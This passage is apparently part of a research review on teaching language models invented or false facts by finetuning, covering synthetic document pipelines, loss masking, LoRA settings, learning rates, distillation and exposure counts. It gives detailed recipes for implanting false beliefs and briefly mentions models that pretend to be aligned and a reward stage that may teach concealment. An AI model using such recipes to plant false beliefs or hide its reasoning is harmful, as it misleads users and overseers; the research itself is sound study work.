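The experiments so far either trained models from scratch or used models that are now old. O'Neill and colleagues compared repeating a statement with using varied examples on Qwen3 models, teaching one invented fact at a time and testing the model immediately afterwards. They repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The varied examples were 24 texts per fact, made up of rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some scenario, and contrasts with the common rule it contradicts. The full set covered 247 facts.

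This comparison produced the accuracy gaps given earlier, 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 with varied examples. The gaps were similar for models with four and eight billion parameters. In the smaller model, they were also similar whether training changed all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the model just needed more training on the repeated statement by raising the number of training steps from 24 to 192. Scores on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high, but scores on application, composition and counterfactual questions did not improve consistently. This check used a single training run, though the difference in gaps between the two kinds of data at 192 steps appeared in all three runs that measured it.

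Some of the 24 texts may also have given away the conclusions. If a training text states that a Zorvathine spoon melts in the freezer, a question about a Zorvathine vessel requires little further inference. To test this, the researchers trained models for 192 steps on 24 texts that contained only restatements of the fact or questions asking for it, with no worked consequences. The gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on many forms of the fact, so whoever writes the examples doesn't have to foresee every use of it. Varied examples also do less damage to facts the model learned earlier.

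All of these facts were invented, and most contradicted something the model knew. A fact that fits what the model already knows might need less variety.

### Which formats and which facts are learned well

O'Neill and colleagues mixed several formats in one training set, so their results do not separate the effect of each. Zhao and colleagues compared formats directly in an experiment with nearly 700 finetuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. They wrote the same facts as question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles and worked reasoning problems, with about 10,000 characters per fact in each format. They tested each model in six ways, using only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when it had the information in its prompt.

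Models did best on tests that resembled their training data. But those trained on question-answer pairs did well on almost every test, and even beat those trained on articles at filling in a gap in an article. Zhao and colleagues suspect that articles do badly because models have trouble recalling a fact from deep in a long text without going through what precedes it, which is also what went wrong with the unshuffled biographies. An article in their data might list a dozen measurements of a single plant.

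Question-answer pairs can be used alongside statements, but the two should go into the same training run. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) finetuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. When the model was trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, it correctly answered 35.9% of questions about the other half. When the two were shuffled together, it answered 74.7%. The mixed run was also longer, which may account for part of the difference. But the model trained in two stages had memorised the biographies just as well. It did almost as well as the mixed-run model on birth dates, which came first in each biography, but much worse on later details.

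Zhao and colleagues also found numbers consistently harder to teach than categories, such as which fossils occur together. The models nearly always gave a number of the right size but often the wrong one, for instance 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues could not determine the cause, but one likely reason is that a category usually has some connection with what the model has already learned about the subject, while nothing makes 578 more plausible than 579. A model will therefore probably learn that Zorvathine "melts when cooled" before it learns "−10 °C", so the test should score the two separately. It made little difference whether the facts concerned real things, invented things or a character for the model to play, which is reassuring for experiments that use invented facts.

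Training on worked examples of problems with several steps gave the best scores on such problems, but the scores were still low, and the models did worse on direct questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest the reversal curse as one probable cause of the low scores. In one example, the fact is that Brenton Browder, a High Commissioner to Australia, met 107 members of its parliament, and the problem asks how many members someone in that position could realistically aim to meet. The problem never mentions Browder, so the model has to get from a description to a name, which is the direction in which the reversal curse makes recall fail. The composition questions of O'Neill and colleagues are easier in this respect because they name the metal.

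### Rote learning followed by a few prompts

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that repetition can still be a good first step. They first made Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token that stood for a relation such as "mother", as in "Gene Finley [token] Cody Ross". Each of the five relations had its own token and 100 invented facts. After 20 passes through these facts, the model scored 36% on ordinary questions about them.

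In the second phase, the model was trained for one pass on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, phrased as normal questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on new wordings rose to 76%, or 91% when the training used ten question wordings instead of one. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the training was in English. The second phase can leave out most of the 100 facts for a relation. In a test on facts about authors, eight passes over one fact with one question were enough for 76% accuracy on new wordings. More thorough memorisation in the first phase also helped, with final accuracy on new wordings rising from 35% after three first-phase passes to 98% after ten.

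This result may not contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models memorised biographies but could not use them, because the memorised text was very different. Only the token separates Gene Finley from Cody Ross, so the model has little except the name and the relation to associate with the answer. The same was true of the birth dates that came right after the name in the biographies. Wu and colleagues also started from pretrained models, which had already learned what a mother is and only had to connect the token with that knowledge.

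Wu and colleagues' results also conflict with those of O'Neill and colleagues less than the title suggests. New wordings of a direct question test recall, and training on repeated statements produced good recall in both papers. Rote learning helped only somewhat on harder questions. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on reversed questions about mothers from 0% to 26% by including some reversed examples in the second phase. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 14% to 36%. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% and 95% on these two tests.

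The method mainly reduces the amount of training text needed. Ordinary finetuning with ten question wordings also reached about 90%, but needed twice as many tokens. The reduction depends on having many facts that share a relation, because the model learns what the token means from some of them and applies it to the rest. For Zorvathine alone, the method would mean repeating the sentence and then adding a few varied examples.

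### Generating whole documents

Synthetic document finetuning takes variety furthest. Slocum and colleagues adapted their procedure from one that researchers at Anthropic published in April 2025, and most later work uses some version of it. For Zorvathine, it would go as follows:

1. **Describe the world.** A model or a person writes the universe context, which might explain who discovered the metal, why it melts in the cold and what people use it for. A model then extracts a list of key facts.
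2. **List document types.** For each key fact, a model proposes kinds of text that could mention it, such as a safety data sheet, a school exam, a news report or a patent application.
3. **List ideas for each type.** One idea for a news report might be a court case about a bridge with Zorvathine bolts that failed in January.
4. **Write the documents.** The model receives the universe context and one idea, and writes the complete text, often several times over.
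5. **Revise once.** A model criticises each document and rewrites it, for example because it is vague about the melting point or contradicts the universe context.

The variety comes from the intermediate lists of document types and ideas. A model told only to write 10,000 texts about Zorvathine will tend to repeat the same few. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 75 document types for each key fact, 40 ideas for each type and between one and ten documents for each idea, which comes to about 16,500 documents per key fact if the average is five and a half. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) filters the lists of types and ideas and draws new ones to keep them diverse, while Sutradhar and Roger discard documents that are incoherent or off topic. Before training, Slocum and colleagues put a tag in front of each document and add ordinary web text, which makes the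 model less likely to bring up the fact where it doesn't belong.

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter, mostly by having Claude rewrite a set of documents with one feature changed. They started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, referred to the fact only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The largest improvements came from removing the contradictions and stating the fact more clearly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. A clear but obviously artificial document is therefore better than a realistic one that only hints at the fact.

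They measured the effect of diversity by varying the number of different instructions used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At the lowest diversity, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater diversity made little difference on direct questions, but it considerably improved results on tests that required the model to use the fact in a task or reason about its consequences. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern with 24 short texts, whereas this experiment used a model with 70 billion parameters and more than a thousand times as many texts.

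The apparent authority of the source hardly mattered. Results were similar whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the scores on some tests, especially one that presented the model with technical descriptions. But those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the loss of technical terms may not be the cause.

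Three further comparisons help in deciding how much effort to spend:

- One round of revision improved the results, while a second left them unchanged or made them slightly worse.
- Documents worked better than plain explanatory text that stated the same things without posing as a memo or an article, even when the amount of text was equal.
- Synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, but only if the model trained on the user's side as well. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's replies gave weaker results.

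Documents worked well here and articles did poorly in the Gemini experiments, but the amounts of text were very different. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) per fact and put many facts into each article. Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens for one universe context, and nearly every document repeated the same few claims. Question-answer pairs are the better choice for a small token budget, but with a large one the format probably matters less than whether the texts are varied and consistent with one another.

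Generating a large number of documents is also not very expensive. For each fact, 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was used for most of the experiments, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

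## Setting up the training run

Depending on the training settings, finetuning on the same 24 texts can leave a model almost unchanged or make it mention Zorvathine even in a soup recipe. The main settings are which tokens count towards the loss, which weights can change, and how far each step moves them.

### Which tokens count

In pretraining, the loss adds up over every token of the text. In finetuning, experimenters often leave some tokens out, which they call masking:

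$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. The model still receives masked tokens as input, but training doesn't push it to produce them. Take the sentence "Zorvathine melts when cooled", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model starts with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
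| Zorvathine | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| melts | 5% | 3.0 |
| when | 40% | 0.9 |
| cooled | 1% | 4.6 |
| Whole sentence | | 17.7 |

More than half of the loss comes from the name, which the model doesn't need to learn to produce because a question about Zorvathine already contains it. Training on the name makes the model more likely to start texts on any subject with "Zorvathine". Masking the name leaves a loss of 8.5, all from the claim about the metal.

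With question-and-answer data, the usual practice is to mask the question. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, computed the loss only on answer tokens. In synthetic chats, however, masking the user's messages weakened the results of Slocum and colleagues. A likely reason is that the user's messages also mention or assume the fact, so masking them removes some of the text that teaches it. Slocum and colleagues had to use chats for the GPT-4.1 models because OpenAI's service offered no way to train them on plain documents, and they still got strong belief in the false facts.

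Masking can also control when a fact comes up. Slocum and colleagues mask the tag they put in front of each document, so the model learns to write about the fact after the tag but not to produce the tag itself. When they included the tag in the loss, belief in the fact fell on some tests. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that their models at Apollo Research could state a taught fact when asked but ignored it while working on a task. To make the fact come up more readily, the researchers dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web text.

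After training on documents, a model can fail to produce the stop token at the end of an answer, so a good answer continues into random tokens or the start of another document. Højmark and Scheurer saw this in 2% to 10% of answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but almost never in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Adding the stop token to the training documents did not fix the problem.

### Full finetuning or LoRA

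Full finetuning can change every weight, so it needs memory for each weight's gradient and for the running averages that the training program keeps. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Suppose $W$ is 4096 by 4096 and the rank $r$ is 16. Then $A$, which is 16 by 4096, condenses the layer's 4096 inputs into 16 numbers, and $B$, which is 4096 by 16, expands those into 4096 again. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and dividing by $r$ means the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. After training, the correction can stay separate or be added to $W$.

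LoRA saves a lot of memory and some computation. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells finetuning tools, counts the multiplications needed per token for an $N$ by $N$ matrix. Full finetuning takes $3N^2$, a third of which are for computing the gradient for $W$. LoRA doesn't compute this gradient and takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$, which in the example is about 34 million instead of 50 million.

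The same study compared how well the two methods learn, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. On small and medium datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full finetuning, provided it was applied to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Applying it only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, worked worse even with the same number of trained values. LoRA also did worse than full finetuning when each training step used a large batch of texts, and when the dataset was too big for the added matrices to store. These results measure loss on instruction-following and reasoning data, so they are only indirect evidence about recall of facts.

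Even a rank-1 LoRA has more than enough capacity to store a single fact. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it has about three million trained parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network can store roughly two bits per parameter. The sentence about Zorvathine takes a few hundred bits at most. But a very low rank slows learning down. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64 and trained for one epoch (a single pass) on 40,000 documents. At rank 1, one epoch produced much weaker belief, and strong results took ten epochs. The extra computation may be worthwhile for researchers who want to study a very small change in the weights, but there is little reason for anyone else to use rank 1.

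O'Neill and colleagues got similar accuracy gaps from LoRA and full finetuning. However, they chose the learning rate for full finetuning so that its lenient accuracy after the first fact matched LoRA's. Their comparison therefore can't show which method teaches facts better.

### The learning rate

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the learning rate is usually the most important setting. Published learning rates for teaching facts with LoRA differ by a factor of almost 30. The highest comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which trains a model on implications drawn from a passage. *Propensities Please* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to expose models that only pretend to be aligned, also uses a high learning rate.

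| Source | Rank | Learning rate | Batch size | Length and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Adapting Language Models* | 32 | 0.001 | | 10 epochs |
| *Propensities Please* | 32 | 0.0005 | 16 | 50 steps, constant rate |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 0.0002 | 1 | 24 steps per fact in the basic runs |
| Sutradhar and Roger | 64 | 0.00006 | 64 | 8,231 steps, rate falls in a straight line |
| Højmark and Scheurer | 32 | 0.000035 | 8 | About 1,200 steps, rate rises and then falls |

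The shorter runs use higher learning rates. This is because AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating weights, rescales the gradient so that each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. The sum of the rates over all steps is therefore a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This sum is 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 for *Propensities Please* and about 0.021 for Højmark and Scheurer, whose learning rate rises and then falls, averaging half its peak. So the two recipes allow about the same total movement despite their different settings. This fits the observation in *Propensities Please* that the exact settings matter little if the number of tokens per fact and the total movement of the weights stay the same. The sum for Sutradhar and Roger's run is about 0.25, but that run covers more than a thousand facts.

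LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full finetuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times as high. In runs under about 100 steps, it was perhaps fifteen times as high, because $B$ starts at zero and the correction takes a while to grow. O'Neill and colleagues used 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full finetuning, a ratio of about seven. According to the *LoRA Primer*, people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA. The model then learns little, and people can easily blame LoRA or the training texts instead of the rate.

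No single learning rate works everywhere, so it is best to try several. *Self-Adapting Language Models* chose its rate from five values between 0.0001 and 0.002, and O'Neill and colleagues tuned theirs for full finetuning on five spare facts. Using spare facts is important because tuning on the test facts would inflate the score. If several rates clear the recall threshold, the lowest is usually the safest, since forgetting tends to increase as the weights move further.

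### Distilling a fact from the prompt

A model with a fact in its prompt usually answers well, so its answers can be used for training. This is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Both start as copies of the same model. The teacher gets the question and the statement that Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, while the student gets only the question. Both then process the same answer token by token, and training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities resemble the teacher's. If training worked perfectly, the student would answer as if the fact were in its prompt.

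Off-policy and on-policy distillation differ in which model writes the answer that both models process. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it. O'Neill and colleagues had the teacher write one answer per question before training and reused it throughout. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a new answer at every step. According to *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), this helps because a student makes mistakes its teacher would not, and a student trained only on the teacher's answers never learns how to continue after such a mistake. If the student begins with "Zorvathine freezes", on-policy training shows it what the teacher would write next.

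The gap between the two sets of probabilities is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In forward KL, $P$ is the teacher's distribution, so the loss is large when the student gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher. The student has to cover everything the teacher might write, which *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) calls "mode-covering". In reverse KL, $P$ is the student's distribution, and the loss is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. The loss in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) is the reverse KL averaged over the tokens of the student's own answers.

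The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for a new fact. Suppose a sentence about Zorvathine in the cold can continue only with "melts" or "freezes", and the teacher gives "melts" 90% while the student gives it 1%. The student computes these probabilities from a score for each token. The size of the gradient for the "melts" score is 0.89 under forward KL and 0.067 under reverse KL, which is 13 times smaller. If the student starts at 0.01%, the reverse KL gradient is nearly 800 times smaller. Other changes in the same training step can easily outweigh such a small gradient.

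Experiments partly support this arithmetic. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four models from three families. On-policy training with reverse KL raised scores in competition mathematics by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts. Switching to forward KL restored much of the factual learning, whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers. O'Neill and colleagues had more success with reverse KL, although one of their reverse-KL runs collapsed into repetitive text. In their main test of retention, all forms of distillation did worse than direct training on varied examples.

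*MixSD* (2026) has the model write new training texts with the correct answer in its prompt. The texts then state the fact in wording the model was already likely to use, which is meant to reduce the damage finetuning does to the model's other abilities.

### One model for any fact in a tag

All these methods need further training for each new fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this with prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning, which trains one model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document follows a prompt with one fact in the tag and treats that fact as true. They mask the prompt, so the model practises only writing the document. To test the model, they fill the tag with a fact that was not in the training data.

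Their main training set had 526,740 examples covering 1,025 facts. Documents made up 94.4% of it, and some covered true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The other 5.6% were ordinary chats, with answers from the original model, in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question. These chats taught the model to behave normally when the tag gave it no reason to do otherwise. At its best learning rate, a model trained only on documents accepted the tagged fact 57% of the time, but it also showed false beliefs 56% of the time with no tag. Those untagged false beliefs were more frequent at higher learning rates.

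Sutradhar and Roger tried learning rates of 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024, and chose the lowest to avoid this leakage. With the false fact in the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps, so a test of recall alone would not have distinguished them. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level only at 0.00006.

The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The rise mentioned earlier, from 9% to 86% on simple questions about unseen facts, came from training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 facts. Training on only 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and each tenfold increase after that added about ten points, so the first hundred facts brought most of the gain. The larger runs also lasted longer, since each fact came with 100 documents, but more documents alone probably don't explain the rise. In a separate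 experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the belief rate only from 28% to 32%.

The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the result was weaker with facts from other sources and with a larger model. After training on 4,000 facts, the belief rate was about 60% on 50 false claims from two public datasets, compared with 76% on the researchers' own facts. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave answers consistent with about 90% of tagged facts but kept citing the prompt as the source, so its belief rate never exceeded 20%.

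The prompt-conditioned model was also weak under push-back, where a user first asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources state the opposite. It kept asserting the fact more often than an ordinary prompted model, but less often than a model finetuned on that fact alone. It did worst on egregious facts and on events after its knowledge cutoff. It also did worse than the separately finetuned models on questions that assumed the true fact, but was better at telling real things from fictional ones.

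To stop the model from naming the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A second model rewarded answers that acted on the fact and mentioned neither the tag nor the prompt, even in the reasoning. Belief rates on the public claims then rose to between 74% and 100% in three model families. But these high scores are hard to trust, because the reward was almost identical to the measure of success. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned not to mention the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat under push-back, though separate finetuning still did better, and it slightly lowered scores on questions that assumed the true fact.

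A separate training run is still better for a single fact that the model has to keep asserting when someone argues against it. The tag is more useful for trying out hundreds of facts quickly.

### A checklist

Højmark and Scheurer recommend testing the model at several points during training instead of only at the end, and simply talking to it. Many wrong settings have recognisable symptoms:

| Setting | Where to start | Sign that it is wrong |
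|---|---|---|
| Masking | Count answers in question-answer pairs, both sides of synthetic chats, and the text of documents | The loss falls but "cooled" becomes no more likely after "Zorvathine melts when" |
| End of the answer | Count the stop token in chats | Answers run on into random text |
| Learning rate for LoRA | 0.0002 to 0.0005 for short runs, 0.00003 to 0.00006 for runs of a thousand steps or more | Too low: the fact's log-probability barely rises. Too high: control facts change or answers become gibberish |
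| Learning rate for full finetuning | About a tenth of the rate for LoRA | The same signs |
| LoRA rank and layers | Rank 16 to 64 on all layers | A higher rank gives much better recall after the same number of steps |
| Batch size | 1 to 16 | A smaller batch reaches a lower loss on the same texts |
| Length of the run | One to three epochs | Too short: recall is still rising at the end. Too long: the loss keeps falling but recall on held-out questions does not improve |
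| Masked tag and web text | Use both if the fact should come up only where relevant | The model can state the fact but ignores it in tasks |
| Distillation | Forward KL | The student's answers stay the same or turn repetitive |
| Fact in a prompt tag | A low learning rate, with some chats that have no tag | The model asserts false facts when the tag is empty |

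## How many examples a fact needs

Published answers range between one exposure and 40,000 documents, because researchers have counted different things and wanted models to do different things with the fact. A pretrained model can complete a new sentence after about three exposures. Around two dozen varied examples can teach a small model an invented fact well enough to answer new questions about it. Getting a model to act on a false claim has usually taken thousands of documents, and a claim that contradicts basic science may need tens of thousands.

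### Exposures, examples, tokens and steps

Suppose every text in the training set is about the same fact. If there are $D$ distinct texts of $\ell$ tokens each, and the model goes through all of them $E$ times in batches of $B$, then

$$\text{exposures} = DE \qquad \text{tokens} = DE\ell \qquad \text{steps} = \frac{DE}{B}$$

One pass over the 40,000 documents of Slocum and colleagues, in batches of eight, gives 40,000 exposures in 5,000 steps, not counting the web text. The 24 short examples of O'Neill and colleagues, in batches of one, give 24 exposures in 24 steps. The first case has about 1,700 times as many exposures but only about 200 times as many steps.

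Each of these numbers is incomplete. A 500-token document can mention several times that Zorvathine melts in the cold, yet it counts as one exposure. Eight documents in one batch produce a single averaged weight update instead of eight successive ones. The number of distinct texts doesn't show how many times the model trained on them. A published count is therefore hard to reuse without the number of passes, the length of the texts, the batch size and the learning rate.

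### Reciting a sentence

In 2020, Kassner and colleagues ran some of the first controlled tests of how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They generated 800,000 random facts and put 8,000 of them into the training data once, another 8,000 twice, and so on up to 100 times. After training, their model could complete about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. However, they had shrunk BERT to a single layer so that it could not store every fact. Because the facts had to share this limited capacity, the threshold of 15 doesn't carry over to a larger model learning a single fact.

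In the next experiment, each fact appeared only once. The model learned all the facts that fitted a pattern, such as another bird being able to fly, but only about 80% of the exceptions. With ten copies of each exception, it learned all of them, but its score on the facts that fitted the pattern fell to about 90%. Zorvathine is an exception to a pattern, so a model should need to see it more often than a metal that melts when heated.

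Large pretrained models need far fewer exposures to memorise a sentence. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences from blog posts that were newer than the models. After one exposure, almost all the models could recognise the sentences, meaning they assigned a lower loss to the original than to an alternative. This worked even when the alternative differed by a single synonym.

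Orhan then gave each model the first half of a sentence and had it write the rest. After one exposure, the models were far from perfect. After two, the best ones, typically the larger models, did very well, and after three most were nearly perfect. Strings of random words were harder, and even the best models were near chance after two exposures, but they did well after three.

These counts are close to the lowest possible, because Orhan searched about 20,000 training runs for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory. Orhan calls the completion test "recall", but it measures what this report calls recitation.

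Howard and Whitaker (2023) described a related effect in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, published on the website of fast.ai, a research and teaching group. While finetuning a model on multiple-choice science questions, they noticed that the training loss dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2. They suspected that the model had memorised each question after training on it once.

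To test this, Howard and Whitaker raised and lowered the learning rate during each of two passes. In the second pass, the loss fell sharply on questions that the model had first seen at a high learning rate, and rose again on those it had first seen at a low one. This is good evidence that one exposure can have a lasting effect, and that the learning rate affects how strong it is. But the loss on questions outside the training set got worse in the same period, because the model had become overconfident. Howard and Whitaker also speculated that paraphrasing the training data might no longer help much if models memorise so quickly. Later experiments with varied examples have shown that it still helps a great deal.

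### Thousands of documents for a false fact

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a false fact. The models usually began to answer in line with the fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle facts and those from before the knowledge cutoff was already high on open and multiple-choice questions. More documents continued to raise belief in egregious facts, as well as scores on a harder test that confronts the model with detailed descriptions of the false fact.

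These runs changed both the number of documents and the length of training, so they can't show which matters. Slocum and colleagues also ran a test that held the number of training steps constant and varied only the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible facts, going through 2,000 documents twenty times worked as well as going through 40,000 once. It worked less well for egregious facts, and for one of them the rate of belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

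For a plausible fact, then, the threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 is mostly a number of exposures, so documents can be repeated. Repeating them cuts the cost of the data from about $80 to $4, although training takes just as long. For a very implausible fact, additional distinct documents are worth paying for.

Recent practice falls in the same range. Sutradhar and Roger trained each of their 25 single-fact comparison models on 10,000 documents for one pass. *Propensities Please* reports good recall after about one million tokens, in experiments that taught one or two key facts at a time. Its standard training set is twice that size to be safe, with 1,000 documents averaging 2,000 tokens each. A million tokens is at the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues found, although the equivalent 500 or so documents is far below it. The training also used a high learning rate and aimed at recall,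 which is easier to achieve than belief.

### Prior plausibility as a predictor

How much training a fact needs depends heavily on what the model already expects. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the model's log-probability for the false answer before finetuning accounted for about 60% of the differences between facts. That is enough to sort facts into easier and harder ones before generating any documents. But the comparison doesn't show how many documents a hard fact needs, because all 24 facts received the same amount of training.

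In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Each pass through the data contained five wordings of each fact, and they tested the model after every pass. The share of correct codes rose from 2.8% before training to 71.9% after twenty passes, or 100 exposures per fact.

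Before training, they had also sampled 50 answers to each question. If even one of the 50 was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the fact, meaning knowledge that its single most likely answer doesn't reveal. These facts took much less training:

| Sampled answers before training | Average passes until the model gave the right code | Exposures | Learned after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
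| At least one of 50 right | 2.9 | About 15 | 98.4% |
| None right | 11.4 | About 57 | 69.7% |

About 30% of the facts without latent knowledge remained unlearned when training stopped, so the true average for this group must be higher than 57 exposures. Among facts with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10% of samples took one pass on average to learn, compared with 3.4 for the rest.

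Facts took less training if their codes appeared more often in the research literature, or if the catalogue linked the medical term to more diseases. How often the term itself appeared in the literature made no significant difference. This suggests that prior exposure to the connection between term and code helps the model learn the fact, and that familiarity with the term alone helps little.

Sampling fifty answers takes little compute and shows how well a model already knows a real but obscure fact. For an invented fact, the answers will almost always be wrong, so log-probability is a better measure. With Zorvathine, one could compare the probabilities of "cooled" and "heated" after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when". The more probable "heated" is relative to "cooled", the more training the model will probably need to learn that Zorvathine melts when cooled.

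### Counts from pretraining data

Another approach is to count how often facts occur in a model's pretraining data and check which ones the model knows. This tends to give much higher estimates of how many examples a fact needs. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as occurring whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence, and tested the models by having them rank possible answers. The models scored between 26% and 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, and between 79% and 89% on more frequent ones.

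These counts don't show that a fact needs a thousand exposures. A sentence can mention Boeing and the Boeing 747 without saying that Boeing makes the 747, and a sentence that states the fact with a pronoun can be left out of the count. The group below 1,024 also combines facts that occurred once with facts that occurred several hundred times.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used a larger model, OLMo-7B, and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. For 1,197 facts in twelve languages, the probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the count ($r = 0.93$). In English, the cutoff that best separated known facts from unknown ones was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly.

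However, the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so assuming that it knew every fact would have predicted its answers almost as well as the cutoff did. The cutoff of 108 is therefore weak evidence of how many documents a fact needs. The cutoffs for other languages range from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, which also suggests that they depend on much more than how hard a fact is to learn.

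Inserting invented facts into the pretraining data avoids uncertainty about how often each fact appears. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) created 2,048 such facts, wrote many different documents about each, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

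Seeing a fact in another language helped very little. In a model with 360 million parameters that learned English and Arabic, a text in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9% as much as a text in the same language as the questions. A thousand Arabic texts helped with English questions about as much as nine English ones. In a model with seven billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to differences in tokens. When they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens, facts from one copy didn't transfer to the other at all.

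Models that have finished pretraining may do better, since Wu and colleagues found that models taught facts in English could recall them in four other languages. Still, it is safer to count only texts in the language of the test questions.

Another reason a fact needs many exposures in pretraining is that other text dilutes it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models with one and eight billion parameters memorised a text less well from the larger set. Models could also forget a text that appeared only in an earlier phase of training. Finetuning on a single fact needs fewer exposures because it involves much less unrelated text and the model is tested soon afterwards.

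### Why the counts differ

The table puts the main results together.

| Source | Largest model tested | What the model had to do | Training per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan | 13 billion parameters | Complete the training sentence | 3 exposures |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8 billion | Answer new questions about an invented fact | 24 varied examples, one pass |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | 8 billion | Give the code for a medical term | About 15 exposures with latent knowledge, over 57 without |
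| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | Answer questions about real facts from pretraining | 108 English documents as the best cutoff |
| Christoph and colleagues | 432 million | Rank answers about real facts from pretraining | Mostly right above about 1,000 sentences |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | Answer in line with a false fact | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, more for egregious facts |

The largest differences probably come from what the model has to do. Recognising a sentence takes one exposure and reciting it takes about three, while answering in line with a false fact can take thousands. Someone who only wants recall may not need all the training in the last row, since O'Neill and colleagues also used only 24 examples to teach facts that contradicted what the model knew. They did not test whether the model would defend those facts in an argument.

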